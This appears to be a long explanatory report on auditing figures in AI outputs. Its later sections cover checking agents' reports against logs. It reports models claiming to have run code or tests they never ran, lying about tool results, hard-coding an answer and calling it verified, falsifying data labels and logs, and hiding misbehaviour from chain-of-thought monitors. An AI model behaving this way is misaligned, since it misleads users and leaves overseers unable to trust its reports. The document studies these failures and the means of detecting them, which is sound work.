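Numbers in the same sentence can differ in whether an auditor can recompute them, look them up, or do neither. In "sales rose 12% to $4.5 million", the auditor can recompute the 12% if the answer also gives last year's sales. They can look up the $4.5 million if the company files public accounts, but otherwise an outsider has nothing to compare it with.

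### Repeating the calculation

Suppose a chatbot summarises a hospital study as follows: "Average waiting times fell from 48 to 36 days, a drop of 33% (t(58) = 2.10, p = .004)." The study is invented for this example. The percentage change is

$$\frac{36-48}{48} = -25\%$$

Rounding cannot explain the difference. If the unrounded averages were between 47.5 and 48.5 days and between 35.5 and 36.5 days, the drop would be between 23% and 27%. Dividing the 12 days by the new average instead of the old one gives 33%, so that is a likely cause. But a drop from 54 to 36 days would also be 33%, so the calculation shows only that at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

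For t(58) = 2.10, the usual two-sided test gives a p-value of .040 and a one-sided test gives .020, so the summary's .004 matches neither. Statcheck, which recomputes p-values this way, would report an inconsistency but not a gross one, because .004 and .040 are both below .05.

Slips like these seem typical when a model calculates. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tested models on everyday calculations, rounding and arithmetic errors dominated, while hallucinations and refusals made up at most 1%. An auditor can catch such slips only if the answer gives the inputs.

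### Looking up a figure in a company's accounts

Companies listed in the United States file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and tag the figures using a machine-readable standard called XBRL. The tags record what each figure measures, the company and period it covers, and its unit. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a program that uses these tags to check models' answers. It finds the relevant figures, works out the calculation without relying on the model's answer, and accepts or rejects the answer. If it cannot establish the figures or the formula, it abstains.

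One test question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. The filing gives $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs, which add up to $62,151 million. "$62.2 billion" is therefore a correct answer, but a program could still reject it for any of these reasons:

| Step | What the program has to establish | How it could wrongly reject the answer |
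|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The number and its scale | It reads "62.2" and misses "billion" |
| Entity | Apple Inc. | It opens the accounts of Apple Hospitality REIT, a hotel company |
| Definition | Operating expenses without the cost of goods sold | It includes that cost and expects $283.1 billion |
| Period | The year that ended in September 2025 | It uses the previous year and expects $57.5 billion |
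| Unit | The filing is in millions of dollars | It compares 62.2 with 62,151 |
| Rounding | The answer is given to the nearest $0.1 billion | It tolerates a difference of only $0.5 million |

The last row follows from VeriFin's own rule, which allows an error of half a unit in the last place that the filing reports. For a filing in millions, that is $0.5 million. The answer "$62.2 billion" is $49 million too high, so the rule, taken literally, would reject it. A tolerance based on the precision of the answer, here $50 million, would accept it.

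Researchers can disagree about whether a rounded figure is wrong. In the example of a wrong figure in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a model puts the Philippines' 2024 growth at 6% when the official figure is 5.7%. But 5.7 rounds to 6, so the answer is wrong only if it implies more precision than a whole number.

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on 600 questions about 28 companies. It accepted no wrong answers from any of six models, but it rejected some correct ones. In one case it compared a correct figure for fiscal 2025 with the accounts for 2026, and in another it confused the value of property before and after depreciation. For GPT-5.5, it accepted 560 correct answers and rejected 40 answers, of which only 3 (7.5%) were wrong. For Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, 231 of the 294 rejected answers (79%) were wrong.

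The figure for GPT-5.5 is low because the model was rarely wrong. An auditor who counted every rejection as an error would put its error rate at 6.7% instead of 0.5%.

The 600 questions also suited VeriFin because Hall and colleagues built them from calculation rules in the filings' own tags. On two other sets of questions, VeriFin abstained on 20% and 30% of GPT-5.5's answers.

### Correct digits with the wrong meaning

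In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) asked ten small open models 1,000 questions about the filings of 45 large American companies. The models received three pages for each question and had to give the number, the page it was on and a quotation containing it. A program checked that the quotation was on the page and contained the number.

About one in six answers that passed these checks was still wrong. Most of the wrong answers gave an incorrect value for a figure that was on the pages. Of these incorrect values, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, 30% came from another period or column of the right line, and 13% were for the wrong item. For example, when asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the first nine months of 2025, the model quoted the right line, which contains four figures, but gave −2,874 instead of 3,145.

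Nandula also gave the models a second attempt when an answer failed a check, and told them which check. Accuracy rose by up to 3.9 percentage points, but the number of wrong values that passed never fell, and for four models it rose significantly. A model could satisfy the checker by finding a line that happened to contain its wrong number.

Larger models make similar mistakes, though less often. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 540 questions about SEC filings and scored the answers on two separate checks. The value check compares an answer's digits with those in the cited source. The binding check tests whether the number refers to the company, concept, period and unit stated in the answer. The paper calls a number that passes only the first check "right number, wrong account".

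For example, they asked how many shares in Take-Two Interactive, a video game publisher, the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. One firm in the group did hold 256 shares, but the group as a whole held 2,854,645. Claude Opus 5.5 turned $542 of an executive's deferred pay into "$0.54 million", because it read a column in dollars as thousands. The table gives shares of all the numbers that the program could score:

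| Model | Passed the value check | Right number, wrong account |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 14.9% |

These rates would probably differ in deployment, because many of the questions contained deliberate traps and the models could read only short excerpts from the filings. The rates also depend on the scoring program. Under the program's first version, Claude passed the binding check on 70.8% of its numbers. After the team fixed 18 kinds of scoring error, Claude passed on 93.8% with the same answers, so nearly four-fifths of its apparent failures were scoring errors. A financial analyst then reviewed a sample from all three models. The review suggests that about 20% of the remaining failures on this check and about 5% of the passes were wrong.

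Searching for a number anywhere in the source would miss most errors in which the number is there but refers to something else. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines papers written by AI research agents and reports that such a search accepted 87–95% of the numbers that the agents had taken from the wrong experiment, metric or run.

### Official statistics and trial registrations

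Many official statistics are in public databases that a program can query. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models the same 100 questions about population and health in Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models averaged 20% correct on Nigeria and about 50% on the other two countries. No model exceeded 31% on Nigeria in any language. In a further test covering all 54 African countries, one of the best models got 26% of the statistics right, compared with 96% of the questions on culture. These tests measure recall, so chatbots that search the web may do better. But the results show that a model's error rate on American figures is a poor estimate of its error rate on other countries.

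For the 54 countries, the team took the correct values from the databases of the World Bank and the Demographic and Health Surveys. Official sources sometimes disagree, and the team chose only one for each statistic, so a model that gave a different figure from another official source would fail the check. Revisions cause the same problem, since a growth rate that was correct in March may have been revised by September. To choose the right record, an auditor needs to know which period and release the answer refers to. OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that reference periods and revision footnotes can get lost when people get statistics through chatbots.

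*StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is working on to avoid the problem. The language model only writes a query, and the official database supplies the number. An auditor can then read the query to see which figure the system requested.

Trial registrations record what researchers planned to measure before they had results, so an auditor can use them to check an AI-written summary that names a trial's main outcome. But published papers often depart from the registration. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that a project examining 67 trials in leading medical journals found an average of 5.4 undisclosed added outcomes per trial. An accurate summary of such a paper could fail the check because the paper itself departs from the registration.

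### Asking the same question again

If there is no record to consult, an auditor can repeat the question and see whether the number changes. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT* (2026) describes how Tebrake's team requested the same table of seven countries' growth rates ten times in one conversation. Researchers for the Market Research Society, a British professional body, asked several chatbots about the United Kingdom's 1973 gross domestic product. The society's *Inaccuracies of generative AI based search tools for extracting data* reports that all the answers were plausible, few were right and none were repeatable.

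A changing answer is a warning sign because a past growth rate has only one correct value for a given definition and release. If a model gives $n$ answers and its most common figure appears $m$ times, at least $n-m$ of them are wrong. For example, if a chatbot gives 5.7% in four of ten answers and no other figure more often, at least six are wrong. The auditor must check that the answers use the same definition and differ by more than rounding. A chatbot with web search may also give different figures because it found different pages.

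*Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) explains that a model's repeated answers to a question tend to cluster when the training data supports them well and scatter when the model is guessing. It adds that repeated answers share the model's systematic mistakes, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Models can also repeat invented answers, as they often did with package names.

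Repeating a question is a weak test of a numerical answer. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models selected genes from experimental results using a statistical threshold. Their selections were almost identical from one run to the next, but some shared no genes with the selection made by standard statistical software. Repeating the question within one conversation is an even weaker test, because the model can see its earlier answers and copy them.

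### Forensic tests on data that models invented

A model can also produce a whole spreadsheet of invented patients. In 2023, researchers used GPT-4 to make a fake data set for a trial of two eye operations. *Nature* asked the biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu to check it, and they found inconsistencies only after a thorough examination, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine.

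Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) tried forensic tests on a larger scale in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*. They had GPT-4o invent 12 data sets for three fictional eye studies and ran 304 tests on them, of which 103 (34%) found signs of fabrication. Some patients' names did not match their gender, some first visits fell on weekends, and ages did not fit the dates. Final digits repeated too often, and variables were almost uncorrelated.

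The researchers then built a version of the chatbot with instructions to avoid such flaws, and it produced 12 more data sets. This time only 14 of the 304 tests (4.6%) found a problem, and four of the data sets passed as authentic. Genuine data also fail some tests, and if each test had a false-alarm rate of 5%, they would fail about as often as these fabricated sets did.

Tests that look for human habits may also work less well on models. Investigators sometimes check whether small leading digits are as common as Benford's law predicts, since people who invent numbers often get this wrong. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that the wrong digits in a language model's numerical errors were skewed towards small values and closely followed the law. This suggests a model's invented figures could pass a Benford test, though the experiment did not test whole data sets.

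In *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, Frolov and Kravchenko (2026) showed that ChatGPT could produce convincing fake data for physics experiments. They doubt that statistical tests will be enough to detect such data, and recommend that researchers share large volumes of original measurements, because ChatGPT had trouble keeping long series consistent. Carlisle similarly found far more false data in medical trials from the spreadsheets than from the summary figures. But the protection offered by long series depends on the limits of one chat application in early 2026, so it may not last.

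### AI systems that search papers for errors

Language models can also do the checking. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. One copy of the model listed possible mistakes, and a second reviewed the list and removed false alarms. The system flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

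The researchers checked 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the system found 60% of them. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the papers would contain an average of about 6.5 real mistakes each. But all 60 papers had at least one flag for a potentially serious mistake, so the precision may differ in other papers.

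Mistakes in tables and figures made up 9.3% of the flags, or about 0.4 per paper, while mistakes in formulas and proofs made up 54%. Some numerical mistakes were in the text. For example, one paper gave the size of a data set as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. The system had no search tool, so the correct size must have come from its training. Unlike a recalculation, this kind of flag can't be checked without looking up the data set.

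The number of flagged mistakes per paper at NeurIPS rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. These data don't establish whether chatbots caused the rise. Flags at ICLR, the other conference, were also more common in 2025 than in 2018, and the checker cannot distinguish people's mistakes from models' mistakes. Authors may also have written longer papers or rushed more. The rise persisted when the researchers checked only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, so length alone does not explain it.

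## Can an agent's report of its own work be checked against its logs?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a terminal for running commands or a web browser. When it finishes a task, it usually reports what it did, for example "I ran the tests and they pass". The software around the model can log every action, so anyone with the log can compare the report with what happened. However, these logs are usually private, unlike the citation indexes and package repositories used to check other kinds of output.

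### Matching a claim to an event

A typical log lists the user's request, each command the model sent to a tool, the tool's output, timestamps and the final report. Most commands return an exit code, which is 0 for success and another number for failure. Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer, and the developer can store this "chain of thought" as well.

| Who | What they can usually see |
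|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The whole log, including the chain of thought, unless privacy settings or contracts prevent it |
| Customer who ran the agent | The commands, the outputs and the final report |
| Outsider | Whatever the customer publishes, such as the finished code |

In an invented example, a hotel asks an agent to fix a fault in its booking program. The agent reports: "I corrected the date calculation in `booking.py`. All 48 tests pass. I also checked the booking page in a browser." The log contains four events:

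| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Ran the tests | 3 of 48 failed |
| 10:06 | Edited the date calculation in `booking.py` | File saved |
| 10:07 | Ran the tests | 48 passed, exit code 0 |
| 10:09 | Wrote the report | |

To check the report, an auditor splits it into claims about actions and looks for a logged event that matches each one. The edit at 10:06 supports the first claim, although the auditor would have to check the code to know whether the new calculation is right. The test run at 10:07 supports the second. No event supports the third, because the agent never opened a browser.

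The order of events matters too. If the agent had edited the file again at 10:08, the tests would have passed on an older version of the code, and the second claim would be unsupported. The log also has to be complete. If the agent could use a browser that the log did not cover, the missing event would prove nothing.

An auditor sometimes has to read what the model sent to a tool, as well as check that the log shows the tool was used. In what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web. A program that only checked whether the model had used the browser would accept the claim that it had searched.

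### The actions that o3 invented

In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model had no tool for running code in the tests, but it often claimed to have run some. When a user asked for a large random prime number, o3 gave a number and described the program it had supposedly used to test it. The number was not prime, and when the user pointed this out, the model blamed a copying error. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

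These claims were easy to refute because a model without a code tool cannot have run any code. Their cause was harder to establish. Transluce suggested one possible explanation, that o3 had no access to its reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asked how it had reached an answer, it would have had no record to consult and so produced a plausible story.

### Deception rates in ChatGPT

OpenAI measured how common such behaviour was in real use for its GPT-5 system card, a safety report published with the model in August 2025. A language model acting as a monitor read the chains of thought in a large, representative set of conversations. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a nearly final version of GPT-5's reasoning model. Both figures combine minor and more serious kinds of deception. They also include cases where the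 model ignored an instruction to cite sources, often because there were no relevant ones.

On an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, the monitor had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. If both figures held in real use, where the monitor flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's responses, the true rate of deception would be 2.1% × 0.81/0.84, or about 2.0%. But precision depends on how common deception is in the test set. If half the conversations in that set were deceptive, the monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones. Its false-alarm rate in real use must be far lower, because it flagged only 2.1% of all responses there. The test set must therefore have had a smaller share of deceptive conversations, or honest ones that were harder to judge than usual. With a recall of 84%, the true rate could be as high as 2.5%, but it would be much lower if most of the flags were false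 alarms.

OpenAI has since published separate rates for each type of behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives them for about 200,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4, the latter from March 2026. These are the categories that concern invented actions, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| OpenAI's category | Definition | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
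|---|---|---:|---:|
| Misrepresenting work completion | Claims to have completed the task or answered the question without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | Misstates a tool's output or invents a result | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | Uses the browser to calculate while behaving as if it had searched | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Claims real-world experiences | Claims first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts in the physical world | 49.0 | 34.5 |
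| Claims background work | Tells the user it is working in the background when it is not | 16.0 | 8.3 |

GPT-5.4 misrepresented completed work in about one reply in 390. The rate of "lying about tools" more than tripled between the two models, far too large a change to be chance in samples of this size. However, the rates cover all replies, including those that used no tools. If a tenth of replies used tools, a rate of 206.8 per 100,000 replies would mean about 2% of the replies that used them. A model that uses tools more often could therefore score worse even if its reports were just as accurate. A rate per tool call or per claim about a tool would avoid this problem.

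GPT-5's reasoning model made all of these judgements. OpenAI gave it separate instructions for each category and had it label the last reply in each conversation. For these categories, it could also read the chain of thought. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier system cards, but they could still favour models from their own family. The sample left out business customers, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and conversations with attached files, so many of the longest tasks with the most tool use were missing.

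The rates are also not comparable with the 2.1% for GPT-5, because OpenAI keeps changing the list of behaviours it reports as deception. For GPT-5.4, it added calculator hacking and requests for unnecessary confirmation.

OpenAI has published pre-release forecasts for newer models, which it makes by replaying old conversations with the new model. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI predicted about 30% fewer cases of misrepresented work than with GPT-5.5. When it tested the method by having GPT-5.5 rewrite its own conversations, the simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. That error is larger than the predicted improvement, but some of it should cancel out because both models went through the same simulation. Errors can also be larger, as with GPT-5.4, for which OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, about a twentieth of the actual rate.

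### False reports in coding work

Coding agents take many more actions than a chatbot in one reply, so they have more to report. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, published in September 2026, OpenAI reran the final turn of 54,218 tasks its employees had given to Codex. A language model simulated the tools' responses and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. A monitor then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

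The monitor gave grade 3, for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, on 34 tasks with Astra (0.063%) and 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). It gave neither model a 4. These figures are a poor measure of false reports, because OpenAI usually counts overclaiming success as low severity. The monitor gave grade 1 or 2 on 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Those grades cover 11 categories, including searching for credentials, so 13.62% is an upper limit on the share of Astra's tasks in which the monitor noticed a low-severity false report.

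Part of Astra's improvement may come from how it was measured. The monitor judged behaviour largely from the chain of thought, where Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour, according to the same system card. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Excluding tasks where either model showed such signs did not reduce the difference in grade-3 flags.

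The monitor has had little testing on mild cases. For the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI ran it ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that people had given grade 3, and it flagged them 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, it gave grade 3 or above only 69% of the time. Neither result measures how many ordinary overclaims it misses. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.5 more often acted as though earlier work was its own. A comparison with the log should reveal this if the log goes back far enough.

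Checking an agent's report may require reading its code as well as the list of events, as a case from OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. According to the GPT-5.6 card, the model changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. After a challenge, the model found that the script contained the expected value and had never calculated it from the integral. The log of such a run could still show the script finishing without errors and printing the right number.

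Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes similar cases. In one, the model said it had tested its work from end to end when it had not. In another, it concluded that it had found a security problem, based on a test it had never run. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, counts 886 real sessions and six recurring patterns of failure, including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort. These are examples of the model's shortcomings, so they do not show how often it makes false reports.

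Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task. This finding comes from an automated audit rather than real use. The card also gives a rate from monitoring internal use, fewer than 0.01% of completions, but that rate is for bypassing safeguards and permission checks, not for false claims of completion. The model was less honest than other recent Claude models when instructed to assert something false, so a model can improve on one measure of honesty and get worse on another.

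### Tests with missing tools and false evidence

False reports are rare enough in ordinary use that laboratories also build tests to provoke them. OpenAI's simplest test gives the model a task that needs a web search when the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message does not mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a second test, on coding tasks, the model fails if it misreports completed actions, checks, access to tools or background work. GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and removed the standard instructions that discourage it, so the failure rates would be lower in its products.

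Anthropic tests for a related failure, in which a model claims to have tools it wasn't given or invents the content of a missing file. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for an earlier model, describes two sets of 500 prompts for this. An auditor can check a model's claims about its tools against a list of the available tools, without a log of its actions.

Anthropic's June system card also includes a test of whether a model describes its code honestly. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, reports that 4.6% of the new model's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such a high rate for a model in wide use suggests that most of the test cases are difficult.

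Other tests look for false evidence in the records themselves. In Apollo Research's Log Falsification test, reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 acted deceptively in 3.4% of runs when the instructions stated its goal mildly, and in 21% when they added that nothing else mattered. Apollo also tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated research task. According to OpenAI's card, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. In some cases Astra repeated the false claims when a person asked about them. Apollo considers Astra's low rate weak evidence about how it behaves elsewhere, because it often remarked that it might be in a test.

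If the agent can write to the log, its report may match the log only because the agent wrote the same account in both. The program that runs the commands should therefore keep the log.

### Descriptions of code changes in public repositories

Outsiders can check an agent's description of a code change themselves if the repository is public. On GitHub, a programmer or an agent proposes a change as a pull request, which contains the edited lines and a description of them, so anyone who can see it can compare the two. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) calls a mismatch a "message-code inconsistency". According to the paper, researchers had studied such mismatches in people's commit messages, which describe individual edits, but had rarely examined agents' pull requests.

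*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used several programs to measure the similarity between pull requests' descriptions and their code changes. With CodeBERT, a language model trained on code and text, the average similarity was 0.936 for agents' pull requests and 0.929 for people's. The study concludes that agents' descriptions generally fit the changes.

These scores are weak evidence that the descriptions are true. If an agent changes a date calculation but adds no test, and writes "Corrects the date calculation and adds a test for leap years", the similarity score would probably still be high because most of the description fits the edit. The score also stays high when a quotation leaves out the word "not". A better audit would split the description into claims and check each one against the edited lines.

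A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) advises developers to train agents to consider the whole change rather than just combine commit messages. If an agent adds a feature in one commit and removes it in the next, a description built from the messages could still mention the feature. The paper also suggests that maintainers use length to find very short or poor descriptions, though long descriptions can contain false claims too.

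The edited lines also show only what changed, so outsiders can use them to refute "I added a test" but not "I ran the tests". Many projects have a separate server that runs the tests on each proposed change and posts the result publicly. Outsiders can then check the more important claim, that the code passes, even if they cannot tell whether the agent ran the tests before it wrote the description.

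### Receipts for actions

The test server's result works like a receipt, because the agent did not write it. A tool can issue a similar record for every action and add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. For the $n$th command, a receipt could contain

$$r_n = \big(n,\ \text{command},\ \text{exit code},\ H(\text{output}),\ H(\text{files})\big), \qquad s_n = \mathrm{Sign}_k(r_n)$$

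Here $H$ is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. The tool holds the secret key $k$, which the agent cannot access.

In the hotel example, the agent would have to attach a receipt to each claim. The receipt for the test run at 10:07 would show an exit code of 0 and the fingerprint of the program's files. If that fingerprint matches the one for the delivered files, the tests ran on that version. The claim about the browser would have no receipt, and a program could flag it without another language model as judge. If someone changed "3 failed" to "48 passed" in the stored output, the output's fingerprint would no longer match the one in the receipt. The receipts' running numbers would also show whether the agent had left out a receipt for a failed run.

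Receipts can prove only that a command ran and what it returned. The GPT-5.6 script that already contained its answer would have gotten a valid receipt. A signature shows who issued the receipt, so an outsider still has to trust whoever runs the tool and holds the key.

### Stronger evidence about honesty, but mostly private

A false report about a test run is more direct evidence about honesty than an invented citation. A model without web access may be unable to check whether a paper exists, but an agent that reports "all tests pass" just after the tool has returned "3 of 48 failed" has the correct answer in its context, the text it can read as it writes. The log proves that the answer was there, though it doesn't settle whether the model misread the output or meant to mislead.

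The auditor has to confirm that the evidence was still in the model's context. In long sessions, software often shortens or removes earlier tool outputs to save space, so the model may work from an incomplete summary. Transluce's explanation for o3's stories also involves information missing from the model's context. A useful log therefore records what was in the context when the model wrote its report, as well as what happened.

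Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because the conversations and logs are private. OpenAI has tested WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication, as a substitute for private chats. The company had three of its models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these chats. In 63.9% of comparisons, the results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in real use, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted rates of misbehavior were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for simulations based on recent private conversations. OpenAI validated the method only for chat, and these older chats contain none of the long sequences of tool use that agents now produce.

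Customers could also donate their agents' logs, as chatbot users donated their conversations for Amani and colleagues' study of web links. But an agent's log may contain a company's source code, passwords and customer data, so fewer people are likely to share one. Signed receipts might help, because an auditor could check the agent's claims against them without seeing the full outputs or files.

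## When does a false output show dishonesty and not only error?

A lookup can show that the Marwick and Oyelade paper on back pain does not exist, but it cannot show whether the model that cited it had any sign of this, which an honesty auditor needs to know. A lookup can also miss dishonesty. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a "knowing falsehood" as a statement that the model believes to be false, and notes that such a statement may happen to be true. For example, a model could make up a title that happens to match a real paper, and the citation would pass the lookup.

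### How misconduct investigators separate error from intent

Universities face the same problem when a scientist's data turn out to be false. For research funded by the US Public Health Service, HHS's current rule, *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), counts false data as misconduct only if someone produced them intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The accused has to prove honest error, according to Cohen Seglias' *More Than a Box to Check*.

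Recklessness is the hard case. The rule defines it as acting "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism", according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS ORI Final Rule on Research Misconduct*. Guidance on the rule from the federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2026) adds that a departure from accepted practice does not prove recklessness by itself. Showing that someone should have taken more care does not prove it either, unless they knew of the risk in those circumstances. By contrast, the National Science Foundation's inspector general (NSF OIG, 2021) counts people as reckless if they took a risk without thinking or caring, even if they were not fully aware of it.

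Suppose a doctor pastes a chatbot's references into a paper without checking them, and three turn out to be invented. On ORI's reading, whether the doctor is at fault depends on whether they knew that chatbots invent references, but on the inspector general's reading, it might be enough that they didn't care whether the references were real.

Investigators can't see a scientist's beliefs, so they infer intent from conduct. The Departmental Appeals Board's *Dr. Rameshwar K. Sharma, DAB No. 1431* (1993) describes a case in which the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) accused a scientist of intentionally putting false statements in grant applications. As evidence of intent, ORI cited inconsistent explanations of how the error had happened, a pattern of misstatements, and the scientist's failure to report the errors after discovering them.

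Inconsistent explanations are poor evidence that a model is dishonest, because it may have no access to its earlier reasoning, as Transluce suggested for o3. Patterns of false outputs are better evidence of dishonesty in models than in people, because an auditor can put a model in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail at a time.

### Guessing, misrepresentation or neither

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains made-up facts as statistical guesses. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model trained only to predict text will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

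Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average, which is always better than nothing. If a wrong answer cost $c$ points, guessing would pay only when

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

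With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

This account doesn't require intent, but it doesn't rule out misrepresentation. The paper compares models to students who bluff in written exams, and a student who bluffs misrepresents what they know. In one example, the user asks for a researcher's birthday but wants an answer only "if you know". DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. Even if these were guesses, one can object that the model presented them as knowledge. *AI Deception* (2025) discusses the term "bullshit" for such output, which shows a "reckless disregard for the truth". It reserves the term "deception" for a pattern that recurs across contexts, which would point to learned behaviour rather than random error.

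A more sceptical position is that belief and intent are the wrong terms for a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares some false outputs to the deception of a stick insect. The insect looks like a twig without believing anything about twigs, and training can make a model produce a false sentence that has little to do with its beliefs. Ren and colleagues, who built the MASK benchmark, accept that a model without beliefs could not lie under their definition. They respond by defining a model's belief by its behaviour, as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards another. An auditor can measure that without settling whether the model believes anything in the human sense.

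### Does training reward invented references?

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident answers, so training on their ratings rewards a plausible fabrication over an admission of ignorance. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea on 12 open models (three base models and nine versions of them from later stages of training). Each model answered 900 questions on law, science and medicine, a third of which had no correct citation.

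Asking for citations raised the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation from 34% to 74% in the later, trained versions. Asking for a longer answer, without mentioning sources, raised it only to about 45%. In the three base models the share fell from 9% to 0.8%, but base models rarely cite anything, and a fourth that Naboulsi added later behaved like the trained versions.

Most of the increase had appeared by the end of the first stage of further training, in which a model imitates example answers. The next stage, which uses preferences between answers, added less. Imitation may therefore matter more than reward, since the examples show what a well-sourced answer looks like. Naboulsi also predicted that further training would increase fabrication most for obscure papers, where the incentive to fabricate is greatest, but it did not. The study's conclusion on reward hacking is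 "possibly, but not proven", because plain instruction-following could explain the same results.

### Asking a model about its own references

Whether a false output counts as misrepresentation depends on whether the model has any sign that it is inventing. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had several models each produce 1,000 titles on computer science topics and searched the web for each one. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles.

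The researchers then asked each model directly whether each paper it had named existed, ten times per wording, and calculated the share of "yes" answers. They also asked who had written the paper, three times in separate sessions, and measured how much the lists of names agreed. A model that has memorized a paper's details should name the same people each time.

For GPT-4, the best direct question reached an AUC of 0.887 and the question about authors 0.878. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen real title gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Both questions worked poorly on the smaller Llama 2 models. GPT-4 could tell many of the papers it invented from real ones without looking anything up, just as models could often identify invented package names when asked.

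Consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, but it named the same two authors all three times because they wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The result also shows only that the model could recognise an invention afterwards. It may have had no such signal while writing the title, just as a person may notice a misspelling only on rereading.

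### Signals inside the model

Researchers can look inside an open model for a signal as it writes. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found internal features in Google's Gemma 2 models that separate names the model can recall facts about from names it cannot. One feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelt "Michael Joordan". Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the smaller model made it decline almost every question, while strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about a basketball player who does not exist.

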